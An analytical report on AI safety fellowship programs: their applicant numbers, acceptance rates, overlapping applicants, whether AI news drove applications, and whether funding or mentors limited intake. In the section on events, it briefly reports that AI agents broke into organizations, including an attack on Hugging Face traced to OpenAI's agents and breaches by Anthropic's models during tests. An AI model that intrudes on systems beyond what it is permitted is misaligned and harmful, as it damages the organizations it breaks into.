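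Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people to work with Anthropic researchers for four months. It takes applications continuously, so even a published total would be hard to assign to a round. Computing alone costs about $15,000 a month per fellow, or $60,000 over the four months, which is twice what MATS spends per fellow on stipend and computing together.

We found neither the number of applicants nor the number of places for seven other fellowships. LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor. PIBBSS is aimed at people with doctoral-level experience, and Constellation runs Astra, which has tracks for research, security and field-building. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027. The other three, GovAI, IAPS and Horizon, work on policy. GovAI's fellowships last three months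 (GovAI, *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*), and Horizon places people in Washington. Some of these programs may have published counts that we did not find.

### Pivotal and the claim that acceptance rates held steady

Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London with outside mentors. It has published places but no applicant counts, so the number of applicants has to come from its estimated acceptance rate of roughly 3.5%:

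15 / 0.035 ≈ 430 applicants in 2024

38 / 0.035 ≈ 1,090 applicants in 2025

These results assume that the rate was the same in both years. Pivotal estimated it for one upcoming round and warned that it would depend on how many people applied, so the 2024 figure in particular could be far off. For the third quarter of 2026, about 25 places at a rate of around 3% imply 830 applicants, or 710 to 1,000 if the rate was between 2.5% and 3.5%. Pivotal had also shortened its forms for that round, which may have attracted more applicants.

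The Pivotal author guessed that capacity had kept pace with interest, leaving acceptance rates about constant. The author also guessed that the best applicants had become more exceptional, while the standard for the last person admitted had hardly changed. The author gave only one example, Pivotal's own growth.

Some programs had already moved the other way. At AI Safety Camp, the share of applicants who joined a team fell from 51% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, and MATS's rate for complete applications halved between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025. ARENA initially fits the guess better, since its rate stayed between 7.8% and 9.6% from its fifth round to its seventh.

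In 2026 the guess failed for ARENA too. Applications rose by 54% between the seventh and eighth rounds, while places fell by two. Wider advertising probably explains little of the rise, since ARENA still advertised in fairly narrow channels, such as its mailing list and the 80,000 Hours job board. The application window also shrank from 19 days to 13. SPAR's acceptance rate fell from about 21% to 8% in the year to autumn 2026, even though it added places.

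ERA's rate may have fallen further than either. One applicant accepted for 2026 believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round and 1% got an offer. The 1% is hearsay, but the applicant seems to have been well informed, since ERA's *About the Fellowship* also gives about 20% as the share invited to a first interview. With about 30 places, a 1% rate would mean around 3,000 applicants, nearly five times the 631 in the earlier round.

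Capacity grew at most of these programs, as guessed, but applications grew faster. The acceptance rate may still have stayed roughly constant at Pivotal, which more than doubled its places in a year, something few other programs did.

It is harder to check whether admission standards stayed the same. In ARENA's eighth cohort, 12 of 26 participants held or were pursuing doctorates, compared with 7 of 29 in the seventh. But the eighth cohort rated its own skills lower on arrival, at 3.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning compared with 4.0 for the seventh. ARENA attributes this to academics from other fields being especially aware of what they didn't know. That is plausible, but ARENA judged applicants partly on a coding test, and the two cohorts' scores would be better evidence than doctorates or self-ratings.

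### How many fellows in 2026

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, but she doesn't explain how she reached that range. Program organizers were using the same range in April 2026, along with a count of about 20 research fellowships. The two estimates may well have a common origin, so they shouldn't count as independent.

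Twenty fellowships would need to average 100 to 125 fellows a year to reach that total. Many are much smaller, so it is worth adding up the places that are known or easy to estimate.

| Program | Places in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 900 | Over 400 in spring, over 500 expected in autumn |
| MATS | 330 | Three cohorts of 100 to 120, of which only the summer plan is published |
| AI Safety Camp | 170 | 27 to 29 projects with about six people each |
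| Anthropic | 120 | 200 fellows spread evenly over about 20 months |
| ERA | 60 | Two rounds of about 30 |
| ARENA | 56 | 29 in winter and 27 in summer |
| Pivotal | 50 | Two rounds of about 25 |
| CBAI and Cooperative AI Foundation | 29 | 15 and 14 |
| Total | About 1,700 | |

Without SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the sum is only about 650. If the range covered full-time fellowships alone, the remaining 13 or so would have to supply 1,350 to 1,850 places, an average of more than 100 each, which is hard to believe. Żurek's best guess is that 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships together produce fellows in the mid-hundreds each year, or roughly 30 per program.

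The total therefore almost certainly includes SPAR's part-time, unpaid mentees, who could make up 40% of it. With SPAR and the camp included, the other programs need to add only 300 to 800 places, which is quite possible. So 2,000 to 2,500 is a believable number of people doing some supervised research in 2026, but it would seriously overestimate the number of paid, full-time research places. That number is probably closer to 1,000, give or take a few hundred depending on the size of Astra and the other programs without counts.

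It is also unclear whether the total includes governance fellows. Żurek gives the total while discussing technical research and estimates governance separately, but the organizers' count seems to cover policy research as well. The organizers' count leaves out about seven fellowships, with around 300 fellows this year, for people who want to run programs and organizations rather than do research.

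Her other claim about the whole field is that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The data behind it do not seem to have been published by early October 2026, and the counts that have been published don't show many rates that low. ARENA, the Cooperative AI PhD fellowship and MATS's summer 2026 round all accepted between 4% and 6% of applicants, and SPAR accepted a larger share. Only the fellowship in Cape Town, at around 1%, and ERA, if the figure from its accepted applicant is right, are clearly below 3%.

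Her claim could still be correct. Pivotal estimates that programs like its own accept 1% to 5% of applicants. The programs without public counts include several of the best known, which may attract the most applicants per place. A program might also have given her a count that included everyone who started an application form. But nobody outside those programs can currently tell how many accept less than 3% of applicants, or how they counted applicants.

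### The same applicant in several counts

An applicant's chance of getting into at least one program can be higher than the acceptance rate at any of them. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same four programs, which have 50 places each. Each program has an acceptance rate of 5%, and the combined rate is also 5%, with 200 places for 4,000 applications. But if nobody takes more than one place, 200 of the 1,000 applicants get in, or 20%.

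The 20% is a maximum. If the programs run at different times of year and all choose the same 50 people, only 5% of applicants get a place. If each program chose at random, the share with at least one offer would be:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

Real programs select for similar qualities, so their offers overlap more than random ones would. But when full-time programs run at the same time, a person with three offers has to decline two, and those places can go to people on the waiting lists. This pushes the share back toward 20%.

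Double counting can also make interest appear to grow when it hasn't. If the same 1,000 people each apply to two programs one year and four the next, total applications double and the acceptance rate at each program may fall. A commenter on Pivotal's estimate described submitting as many applications as they had energy for, and shorter forms let people submit more.

In a single season, one applicant spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs: SPAR, MATS, Astra, ERA, LASR Labs, an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and MARS, a mostly remote mentorship program. SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers. The applicant took part in SPAR, accepted Astra's offer, and withdrew from LASR's selection process before the final interview. Seven programs therefore counted this person as an applicant, but the person took only one full-time place. Astra and MATS share reference letters and coding-test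 scores, so applying to both takes little extra work, and their applicant pools probably overlap more than most.

Reviewers also notice the overlap. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising candidates they have reviewed, so that other fellowships don't have to repeat the review. It gives no figure for how many candidates apply to more than one program.

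The data on people who got in is better. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles to cover 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, IAPS and PIBBSS. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Together, the 647 people had filled at least 786 places.

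Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one afterward, while at ERA the shares were 9.5% and 20.2%. ERA thus seems to come earlier in people's careers, though not always, since ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes someone who had already completed both LASR and MATS. The most common links in Clay's data were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA (13 each), followed by MATS with AI Safety Camp and GovAI with IAPS (nine each).

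These numbers probably understate the overlap. People often leave less competitive programs off their profiles, as Clay points out, and current fellows haven't had time to do another fellowship. The dataset is also missing some IAPS fellows. It contains only 12, four of whom did another fellowship, but it has nine links between IAPS and GovAI, so some GovAI alumni must have listed an IAPS fellowship without appearing among the IAPS profiles.

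Clay's data covers only people who got a place, so it can't show how many applicants the programs share. Overlap is likely to be much greater among applicants than among fellows, since a person can apply to seven programs in a season but attend only one or two.

No count of distinct applicants across the programs is known. SPAR, MATS and ARENA all closed applications between 14 January and 8 March 2026, with 2,400, 2,203 and 571 applicants. The total was between 2,400 people, if everyone who applied to MATS or ARENA also applied to SPAR, and about 5,200, if nobody applied to more than one program. The three programs had roughly 550 places, so between 11% and 23% of these people got in, assuming that nobody took two places. The programs could replace this range with a single number by comparing applicants' email addresses.

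## Did applications rise after capability news?

Where programs have counts from before and after a well-known event, applications mostly grew no faster afterward than they had been growing before. The two possible exceptions are MATS around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and SPAR in autumn 2026, when it received about four times as many applicants as a year earlier. SPAR's increase followed AI news that spring and summer, but the published counts don't show whether the news caused it. In each case, whether the program is an exception depends on one number that is missing or doubtful.

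### Events and application windows

Capability news is a dated public event that shows a jump in what AI systems can do, such as the release of a much better model. Warnings are arguments that AI is dangerous, such as those in open letters, books and scenarios, and they don't demonstrate any new ability. Incidents are cases where an AI system did something harmful. People may react differently to each. Someone impressed by a new model might want a job building such models, while someone frightened by a book has more reason to look for a safety program.

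| Date | Event | Kind | Nearby application windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability news | MATS had closed on 24 October |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capability news | MATS closed on 7 May |
| 22 Mar 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training stronger models | Warning | Same MATS round |
| 30 May 2023 | AI researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk | Warning | MATS had closed three weeks before |
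| 20 Dec 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Capability news | SPAR, 15 Dec to 8 Jan; MATS's main round, from January |
| 3 Apr 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years | Warning | ARENA, 6 to 21 June; SPAR, 27 July to 20 Aug |
| 16 Sept 2025 | The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Warning | ARENA, 30 Sept to 18 Oct |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Capability news | OpenAI, 6 Apr to 3 May; Pivotal, to 3 May; MATS, 12 May to 7 June |
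| From 16 July 2026 | Companies disclose break-ins by AI agents | Incident | MATS, to 6 Sept |

(The closing dates for OpenAI and Pivotal come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) and from Pivotal's own call.)

The break-ins began with an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In its incident report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. These incidents were also capability news, since weaker agents couldn't have carried them out.

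Events of different kinds often fall within the same application window. GPT-4 and the pause letter came eight days apart, so an application count from May 2023 can't separate their effects. Organizers don't separate the causes either. In April 2026, some of them attributed the field's move toward the mainstream to *AI 2027*, to the 2025 book, to an earlier essay called *Situational Awareness*, and to the models' growing abilities.

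### How much growth to expect without any news

Applications to these programs were already rising, so a surge has to exceed the usual growth. In September 2025 Kidd gave yearly growth of 70% for MATS and, from Landes, a factor of 4.7 for BlueDot. For a program with a round every six months, the expected growth from one round to the next is the square root of the yearly factor:

1.7^(1/2) ≈ 1.30, or 30% more applications

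4.7^(1/2) ≈ 2.17, or 117% more applications

A doubling of applications between two rounds would be faster than usual for a program growing at MATS's rate but slower than usual for one growing at BlueDot's. Monthly rounds would make a sudden jump easier to see, because the expected rise between rounds would be only 5% at MATS's rate and 14% at BlueDot's.

The change in MATS's application numbers depends on which rounds are compared. MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the next winter, 1,454 for summer 2025 (earlier estimated at 1,400), 1,296 for winter 2026 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Two of the four round-to-round changes were rises far above 30%, at 66% and 71%, but both were from a winter round to a summer round.

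Summer rounds draw more people regardless of the news. The summer 2025 count was 36% above the geometric mean of the winters on either side. Combined with ordinary growth of 30%, this seasonal effect would produce a rise of about 77% (1.30 × 1.36 ≈ 1.77), and neither summer's rise was that large. This is only a rough check because the 36% comes from the same short series.

Comparing each season with the same season a year earlier avoids the problem:

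| MATS rounds compared | Applications | Growth | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 and summer 2023 | About 94 to 461 | About 390% | ChatGPT, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Summer 2023 and summer 2024 | 461 to 1,184 | 157% | Extinction statement |
| Winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25 | 429 to 878 | 105% | None of those listed |
| Summer 2024 and summer 2025 | 1,184 to 1,454 | 23% | o3 |
| Winter 2024–25 and winter 2026 | 878 to 1,296 | 48% | o3, *AI 2027* |
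| Summer 2025 and summer 2026 | 1,454 to 2,210 | 52% | *AI 2027*, the 2025 book |

Growth in the last three rows is below MATS's 70% baseline, even though each period includes at least one widely discussed event. The 52% is probably too high, since the 2,210 seems to include people who submitted only the first form. Growth was fastest in the early years, when MATS was small and little known. After 2023, it was faster in quieter years than in eventful ones.

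### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the remark of May 2023

The first row of that table is the best evidence for a surge at MATS. Applications rose about fivefold in a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the pause letter. But MATS also went from 7 mentors to 15 that year, and the figure of 94 is an estimate based on an acceptance rate.

The application count for winter 2022–23 would help most in dating the rise, because that round closed five weeks before ChatGPT came out. The MATS series starts too late to include it. If about 400 people applied to that round, nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT, but if about 150 did, most of it came afterward.

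Applications to AI Safety Camp barely grew over the same period. The camp received 229 for the edition that began in January 2022, 219 for March 2023 and 240 for January 2024. The January 2024 applicants must have applied after GPT-4 was released, and probably after both open letters too, if the deadline was in November as it was for the eleventh edition. The later counts leave out people who applied to lead projects. Including them brings the January 2024 figure to 280, a rise of 22% in two years. Applications rose much more for the January 2025 edition, to 418.

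BlueDot Impact's records could provide a better comparison. It did no marketing at the start of 2023, when it launched a course only every four or five months. It ran an alignment course that February, so people probably applied around the time of ChatGPT's release. If the next alignment course, after GPT-4, drew many more applications, advertising could explain little of the difference. BlueDot gives the number of people it trained in 2023, but that depended on how many facilitators it had, so it doesn't measure how many people applied.

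The most direct account from an organizer is Kidd's post *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, published on 4 May 2023, seven weeks after GPT-4's release. MATS had advertised its summer round on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants from these sources".

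This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 immediately led large numbers of YouTube viewers to seek research training. It is weaker evidence about total applications, because the remark covers only the new advertising channels. Someone who read about GPT-4 in March and heard of MATS from a friend wouldn't have been part of that influx. A rise of 50% also might not have counted as "massive".

Kidd was also writing three days before the deadline, and many people apply at the last moment, so early counts can be misleading. keesbrinkmans (2026), *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, describes a program for founders whose organizers expected a surge of sign-ups but got five in two days, three of them spam. A few days later, after recruiting hard, they had 30 participants and were turning good people away.

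In the discussion below Kidd's post, MATS explained that AI's new status as "the big thing" was a large factor in its decision to advertise so widely. BlueDot similarly decided to rebuild its courses after o3. Advertising and new courses are usually alternatives to news as an explanation for rising applications, but here they may be ways the news raised applications indirectly.

In the same post, MATS mentioned that student groups had grown. That growth probably began before GPT-4 came out, because the release was only seven weeks before the post and in the middle of an academic year.

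A delayed effect is harder to rule out. Someone who became worried in March 2023 might have taken an introductory course that summer, read and practiced over the winter, and applied to MATS in spring 2024. The 157% rise in MATS applications between summer 2023 and summer 2024 is consistent with this, but an easier application form could also explain it. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes the first form for summer 2024 as quick to fill out. The questions for particular mentors came weeks later, and 8 of the 18 mentors in the first part asked none. In 2023, mentors had generally set applicants demanding tasks.

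### From *AI 2027* to the agent break-ins

*AI 2027* had no visible effect on the available application counts. ARENA received about 280 applications in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out, down from about 330 for its previous round. MATS's winter 2026 round, which recruited later that year, drew 48% more applications than the previous winter's, which was below its usual growth rate. SPAR also took applications that summer, but there is no earlier count to compare with.

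ARENA's applications then rose by 32% in the application window that opened two weeks after the 2025 book, and by 54% in the next window, in February and March 2026. Growth of 70% a year would have meant a second rise of about 24%, to about 460 applications. ARENA received 571, about 110 more. This excess came before Mythos Preview, so Mythos can't have caused it.

OpenAI opened applications for its fellowship in the same month as Mythos Preview. The fellowship was a pilot, so even if OpenAI published a count, there would be no earlier round to compare it with. The 700 applications that Jacob reports for the Lateral Workshop can't be compared with an earlier round either, because they were for its first cohort.

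Application numbers for MATS's two later rounds would be more useful. If applications grew 70% a year, they would rise from 2,210 to about 2,700 for the round that closed on 7 June 2026 and to about 3,100 for the one that closed on 6 September. Much higher numbers would suggest a surge after Mythos Preview in the June round and after the break-ins in the September round. MATS expected only that the June round would be at least as large as the one before. Even these comparisons would be uncertain, because of new tracks and the move from two rounds a year to three.

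SPAR's 6,000 applicants are the clearest sign of a jump in autumn 2026. Whether they are a surge depends on the baseline. Suppose the autumn 2026 window opened in late July, as it had the year before. That is 222 days after the spring window opened, and different growth rates would turn the spring's 2,400 applicants into very different numbers:

| Growth rate assumed | Expected applicants, autumn 2026 | Actual 6,000 compared with this |
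|---|---|---|
| MATS's rate, 1.7 times a year | About 3,300 | 81% higher |
| SPAR's own growth in the previous round | About 5,000 | 20% higher |
| BlueDot's rate, 4.7 times a year | About 6,200 | Slightly lower |

SPAR's own growth is the most relevant baseline, but it relies on a doubtful figure of 1,500 applicants for autumn 2025. The true number could be anywhere between about 940 and 2,380. If it was 940, SPAR was growing so fast that it should have received more than 10,000 applicants in autumn 2026, rather than 6,000. If it was 2,380, SPAR had barely been growing, and 6,000 was a very large increase. Kairos could settle this by confirming the 1,500 figure.

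Kairos said that other organizations also saw sharp rises, which makes a general increase in interest more likely. The founders' program is a small counterexample. Its organizers were recruiting in late 2026, well after the break-ins, and had posted "absolutely everywhere", but almost nobody came at first. The case was unusual, though, because the program was in San Francisco, had a narrow audience, and gave people about a week's notice.

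### Why two rounds a year can't date a jump

Suppose a program gets 1,000 applications in January and 1,950 in July. Ordinary growth of 30% would have brought it to 1,300, so the July count is 50% higher than expected. The two counts would be the same whether the extra 650 people all became interested in the week of a model release in April, after a book came out in February, or gradually over the six months.

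The next January count would help a little. If the program receives about 2,500 applications, growth has gone back to 30% and the July round looks like a one-time jump. If it receives 3,800, growth has become permanently faster. Neither result would show which week the change began, and by then there will be several more events that could be proposed as the cause.

Short application windows make this worse. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that programs run once or twice a year and open only briefly, so many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed by October. Between early June 2025 and early March 2026, ARENA ran three windows, which is frequent for a program of this type, but accepted applications on only 48 of 276 days. Someone moved by news on one of the other days had to wait, and might have lost interest or been persuaded by something else before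 the form opened.

With only a few data points, people also tend to see breaks where they expect them, even when steady growth explains the data almost as well. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that growth in the number of people working on non-technical AI safety seems to speed up around 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, but a linear model fits the data from 2010 to 2025 well.

### Other reasons applications rise

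Higher stipends can't explain much of the growth in applications to MATS. It paid $30 an hour in winter 2023–24. Its call for summer 2026, sent to a linguistics mailing list, offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. Applications had grown roughly fivefold in the meantime. SPAR, which doesn't pay participants, grew faster.

Anthropic offers its American fellows $3,850 a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, about three times what MATS pays. This pay may attract people who then apply to other programs too. If so, applications to those programs should have risen more among people who also applied to Anthropic than among those who didn't. Programs could check this by asking applicants whether they had applied to Anthropic.

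Prestige probably matters more for MATS. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It had no such record to advertise in 2022. If prestige drives growth, applications should rise fastest at established programs and for famous mentors, whereas news about AI should also raise applications to little-known programs.

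Shorter forms and AI writing tools both make applying easier, and both should increase the number of first forms submitted more than the number of tests or interviews completed. A shorter form takes effect in the round when the program introduces it, while AI writing tools should affect many programs at once, especially those that ask for essays, and make applications more alike. Kairos's report of many weaker applications in autumn 2026 fits AI-written applications, but it also fits a wave of newcomers who had just read about the break-ins. Coding-test scores might distinguish these explanations if newcomers attempt the test seriously and people who apply everywhere don't bother.

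Clearer instructions can also raise the number of applications. When BlueDot Impact improved its website and application form in 2024, some people who had already applied said the new website would have made them more likely to apply. Since they had applied anyway, their answers are little evidence of how many people the old version had put off. Randomly assigning visitors to the old or new version over the same period would measure the effect directly.

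The effect of advertising is easier to measure because programs can track where applicants come from. MATS used separate tracking codes for its links on the linguistics mailing list and in the notes to the episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. It can therefore compare rounds after leaving out applicants who came through new channels. If applications still rise, the new channels aren't the only cause. News may also make people more likely to respond to an advertisement, which programs could check by comparing applications per thousand viewers before and after an event.

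New tracks didn't cause the whole rise in applications at MATS between summer 2025 and summer 2026. In summer 2026, 1,683 people chose the empirical track, more than the 1,454 who completed an application for any track in summer 2025. The gap is small, though, and the 2026 count includes people who would not have finished a longer application. A program can separate the effect of new tracks from other growth by counting only applicants to tracks that existed in both rounds.

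Weak hiring of young technical workers is another possible cause. If it mattered at MATS, recent graduates should have made up a growing share of applicants. MATS's figures for education point the other way through 2025:

| Education level | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | About 520 | About 520 | None |
| Master's | About 380 | About 480 | +27% |
| Doctoral | About 240 | About 390 | +66% |

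The numbers are the published percentages multiplied by total applications. Nearly all of the growth came from people at master's or doctoral level. MATS's written summary describes the pool as becoming less formally credentialed, which is true only if the incomplete summer 2026 figures are included. A poor job market might still have affected people with doctorates, or might have come later. Asking applicants whether they had recently lost a job or failed to find one would be more informative than looking at their degrees.

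Better AI could also raise applications through the job market, whether or not applicants worry about AI risk, if companies hire fewer junior programmers because AI can do more of the work. In that case, applications should rise after layoffs and hiring freezes, usually months after a model release, and they should also rise at unrelated training programs.

### A test that could work

A jump in applications would be easiest to spot in a course with rolling applications. BlueDot has run one, which AI Safety Fundamentals' *Intro to Transformative AI* describes as a five-day course with 20 places. Even at BlueDot's growth rate of 4.7 times a year, applications would be expected to rise only 3% a week, so a sudden 50% rise would stand out.

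The test should count sign-ups, and the form should stay open after the course fills. Participant numbers would mostly reflect how many places there were, particularly since BlueDot turns away more than half of the applicants to its main course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* It would also help to count only first-time applicants, of whom MATS had 1,633 for summer 2026. If news brings in newcomers, their number should jump while the number of returning applicants changes much less.

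A comparison course can remove changes that affect the whole organization, such as a new website or more word of mouth. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, lists three courses on AI and one on biosecurity. The estimated effect of an event would be:

Effect = (AI sign-ups after / AI sign-ups before) / (biosecurity sign-ups after / biosecurity sign-ups before)

with each number being a weekly average. As an example, suppose AI sign-ups rise from 100 a week to 180, while biosecurity sign-ups rise from 40 to 52. The ratios are 1.8 and 1.3, so AI sign-ups rose 38% more than the comparison.

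One week of data on each side of the event wouldn't be enough to trust that figure. If people sign up independently, chance alone gives it a standard error of about 24% on a log scale, and the true effect could easily be zero. With eight weeks before the event and four after, the standard error falls to about 10% and the effect probably lies between 13% and 69%. Real sign-ups come in clusters, for instance when a lecturer recommends the course to a class, so the range would be wider.

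The biosecurity course is an imperfect comparison. News that AI can help people make biological weapons would raise interest in both courses, so the formula would underestimate the effect. A disease outbreak would raise only biosecurity sign-ups and could hide a real effect of AI news. Advertising for both courses also has to stay the same, or the test should exclude anyone who came through an advertisement.

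Whoever runs the test should choose the news events before seeing the application numbers. Otherwise, they could find a peak and then look for news to explain it. Running the same calculation on weeks without major news would show how often a rise of that size happens by chance, although such weeks have become rare.

Programs with only one or two rounds a year could instead use counts from their expression-of-interest forms. Nearly all of them keep such a form open between rounds, as cleverhack notes, and weekly counts may already exist. Anthropic also takes fellowship applications continuously, but its application counts would be a less reliable guide to interest in safety, because a release like Mythos Preview also advertises Anthropic as a place to work.

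Application forms could also ask people in which month they first thought about working on AI safety, and only afterward ask what prompted it. Answers from later rounds could show a jump in interest even in a month when applications were closed. In 2023, MATS was already asking people how they had heard of the program, but that doesn't show when they became interested in AI safety, since someone may worry about AI for two years before hearing of MATS.

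Memory would distort some answers, because people tend to link their own decisions to famous events. Asking first for the date, and then for what they read or signed up for that month, should reduce this. Any one round will also undercount interest from the most recent months, because many people who have just become interested aren't ready to apply. A fair comparison across rounds uses the same delay each time, for example by comparing the share of applicants who first became interested four to six months before each deadline.

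## What limited intake: money, mentors or qualified applicants

At most programs that publish figures, applications grew faster than places, so something other than interest must have limited intake. The main possibilities are money, mentors and the number of qualified applicants, and each would affect the figures differently.

### What each explanation predicts

| Bottleneck | After a large grant | After more people offer to mentor | After applications rise |
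|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Intake rises in the next round that can still grow | Programs decline more mentors or give each one fewer fellows | The acceptance rate falls |
| Mentors | Intake stays the same | Intake rises | The acceptance rate falls |
| Qualified applicants | More places stay empty | More places stay empty | Intake rises only if some of the new applicants meet the bar |

Intake may rise after a grant even if money wasn't the bottleneck, because programs ask for money when they plan to grow and funders give more when they think a program can grow well. A sudden loss of funding that the program didn't cause is a better test of whether money limited intake. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the closest example.

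### The FTX collapse

None of the three programs with figures from before and after the collapse took fewer people afterward.

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 31 in summer 2022, about 60 in winter 2022–23 | 60 in summer 2023, 63 in winter 2023–24 |
| AI Safety Camp, online editions | 45 in early 2022 | 65 in 2023, 122 in 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | 400 in 2022 | 500 or 900 in 2023 |

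(The winter 2022–23 cohort at MATS is in the "before" column because its applications closed in October. BlueDot's figure for 2023 depends on whether its published numbers are yearly or running totals.)

MATS had another funder, Open Philanthropy, which supported the winter 2022–23 cohort in November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*. FTX collapsed that same month, but it's unclear whether this money replaced anything from FTX. MATS then stayed at about 60 places for three cohorts, and its organizers said that funding had limited the size of the summer 2023 cohort. So a shortage of money may have stopped MATS from growing for a year, though it didn't shrink the program.

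AI Safety Camp lost money when it froze its FTX-funded grants, but its intake still rose because the organizers worked unpaid. The loss affected the camp a year later, when it nearly closed. High costs were not the problem. One former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought its projects were weaker than those at MATS but clearly worth funding at the price. Some funders who had reviewed the same projects disagreed.

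The table can only include programs that survived. If FTX would have paid for five new fellowships that never opened, the field lost all of their places even though no existing program shrank. The collapse could therefore have reduced the total number of places substantially without the loss appearing in these figures.

### Large grants to MATS and Kairos

In mid-2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two sets of grants for MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. One totaled $3,382,029 (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). The other totaled $2,381,609 and went through a partner organization (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). Together they came to almost $5.8 million, or about $2.9 million per cohort. An earlier pair of Open Philanthropy grants, probably from November 2023, totaled $2.6 million.

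Reports put the next large grant, in May 2025, at $23.6 million over two years. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 on 23 July 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. That is almost exactly half the reported total, so the total is probably right and the payment was probably the first of two. The list shows no second payment, or any other cash donation in 2026, but it may be out of date.

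MATS lists donations totaling $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. The 2024 figure leaves out the $2.4 million that went through the partner organization. If that money is included, donations grew by a factor of 2.4. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

MATS's cohorts didn't grow any faster after the grant. MATS had recruited most of its summer 2025 cohort before the grant, and that cohort had 98 fellows, 27% more than the 77 in winter 2024–25. It then planned 120 places for summer 2026, an increase of 22%. The move from two cohorts a year to three was a larger change. If each 2026 cohort has about 110 fellows, annual intake will rise from 175 to about 330.

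This fits the idea that money limited intake, with a delay of about a year while MATS found space and staff for another cohort. MATS had more willing mentors and qualified applicants than it needed both before and after the grant, so neither would have stopped it from using the money.

SPAR's growth fits less well with the idea that money limited intake. Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2026. By then SPAR had already grown to five times its size at the takeover and expected well over 500 mentees that autumn. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* lists a grant of $886,285 from October 2024, and one year of the new grant is worth 28 times as much. A remote program with unpaid participants and volunteer mentors, like SPAR, can grow a great deal on little money.

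Money did affect what else Kairos could run. In February 2026 it decided to expand, partly because more funding was available. By the time of the announcement, it had grown from three employees to 12. It then sped up its in-person events because so many highly qualified people were applying. It expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. The extra applicants got places within months because Kairos could pay for venues and staff.

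SPAR's spring 2027 round will be a better test of whether money limited intake, since the grant will pay for more computing and staff support. If intake jumps, a lack of that support was probably limiting it, but if intake keeps growing at the old rate, money was never the main limit.

### Why money can be short when funders have plenty

A shortage of grantmakers can limit funding even when money is available. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell says they often leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in the field, so a program it can't or won't fund has few alternatives.

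In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd writes that grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately held back young organizations, and he mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field through mass recruitment. He disagrees with this policy, arguing that later programs and grantmakers can keep their standards high even if many weak candidates enter the field. Kidd runs an organization that would benefit from faster growth, and he gives no examples of programs that funders held back. But if he is right, some programs were short of money because funders who had it preferred to keep them small.

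A new donor would help a program that grantmakers haven't had time to assess. If grantmakers have assessed and rejected a program, it needs to persuade them or find funders with different views, as AI Safety Camp did through small donations.

### Willing mentors and selected mentors

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research and concluded that AI safety organizations are mainly short of senior people who can supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so more funding doesn't immediately let an organization hire more people. Many organizations therefore hire only researchers who need little supervision. Some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

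MATS describes these findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it chose whom to interview. But the conclusion is more credible because it is somewhat awkward for an organization that trains junior researchers.

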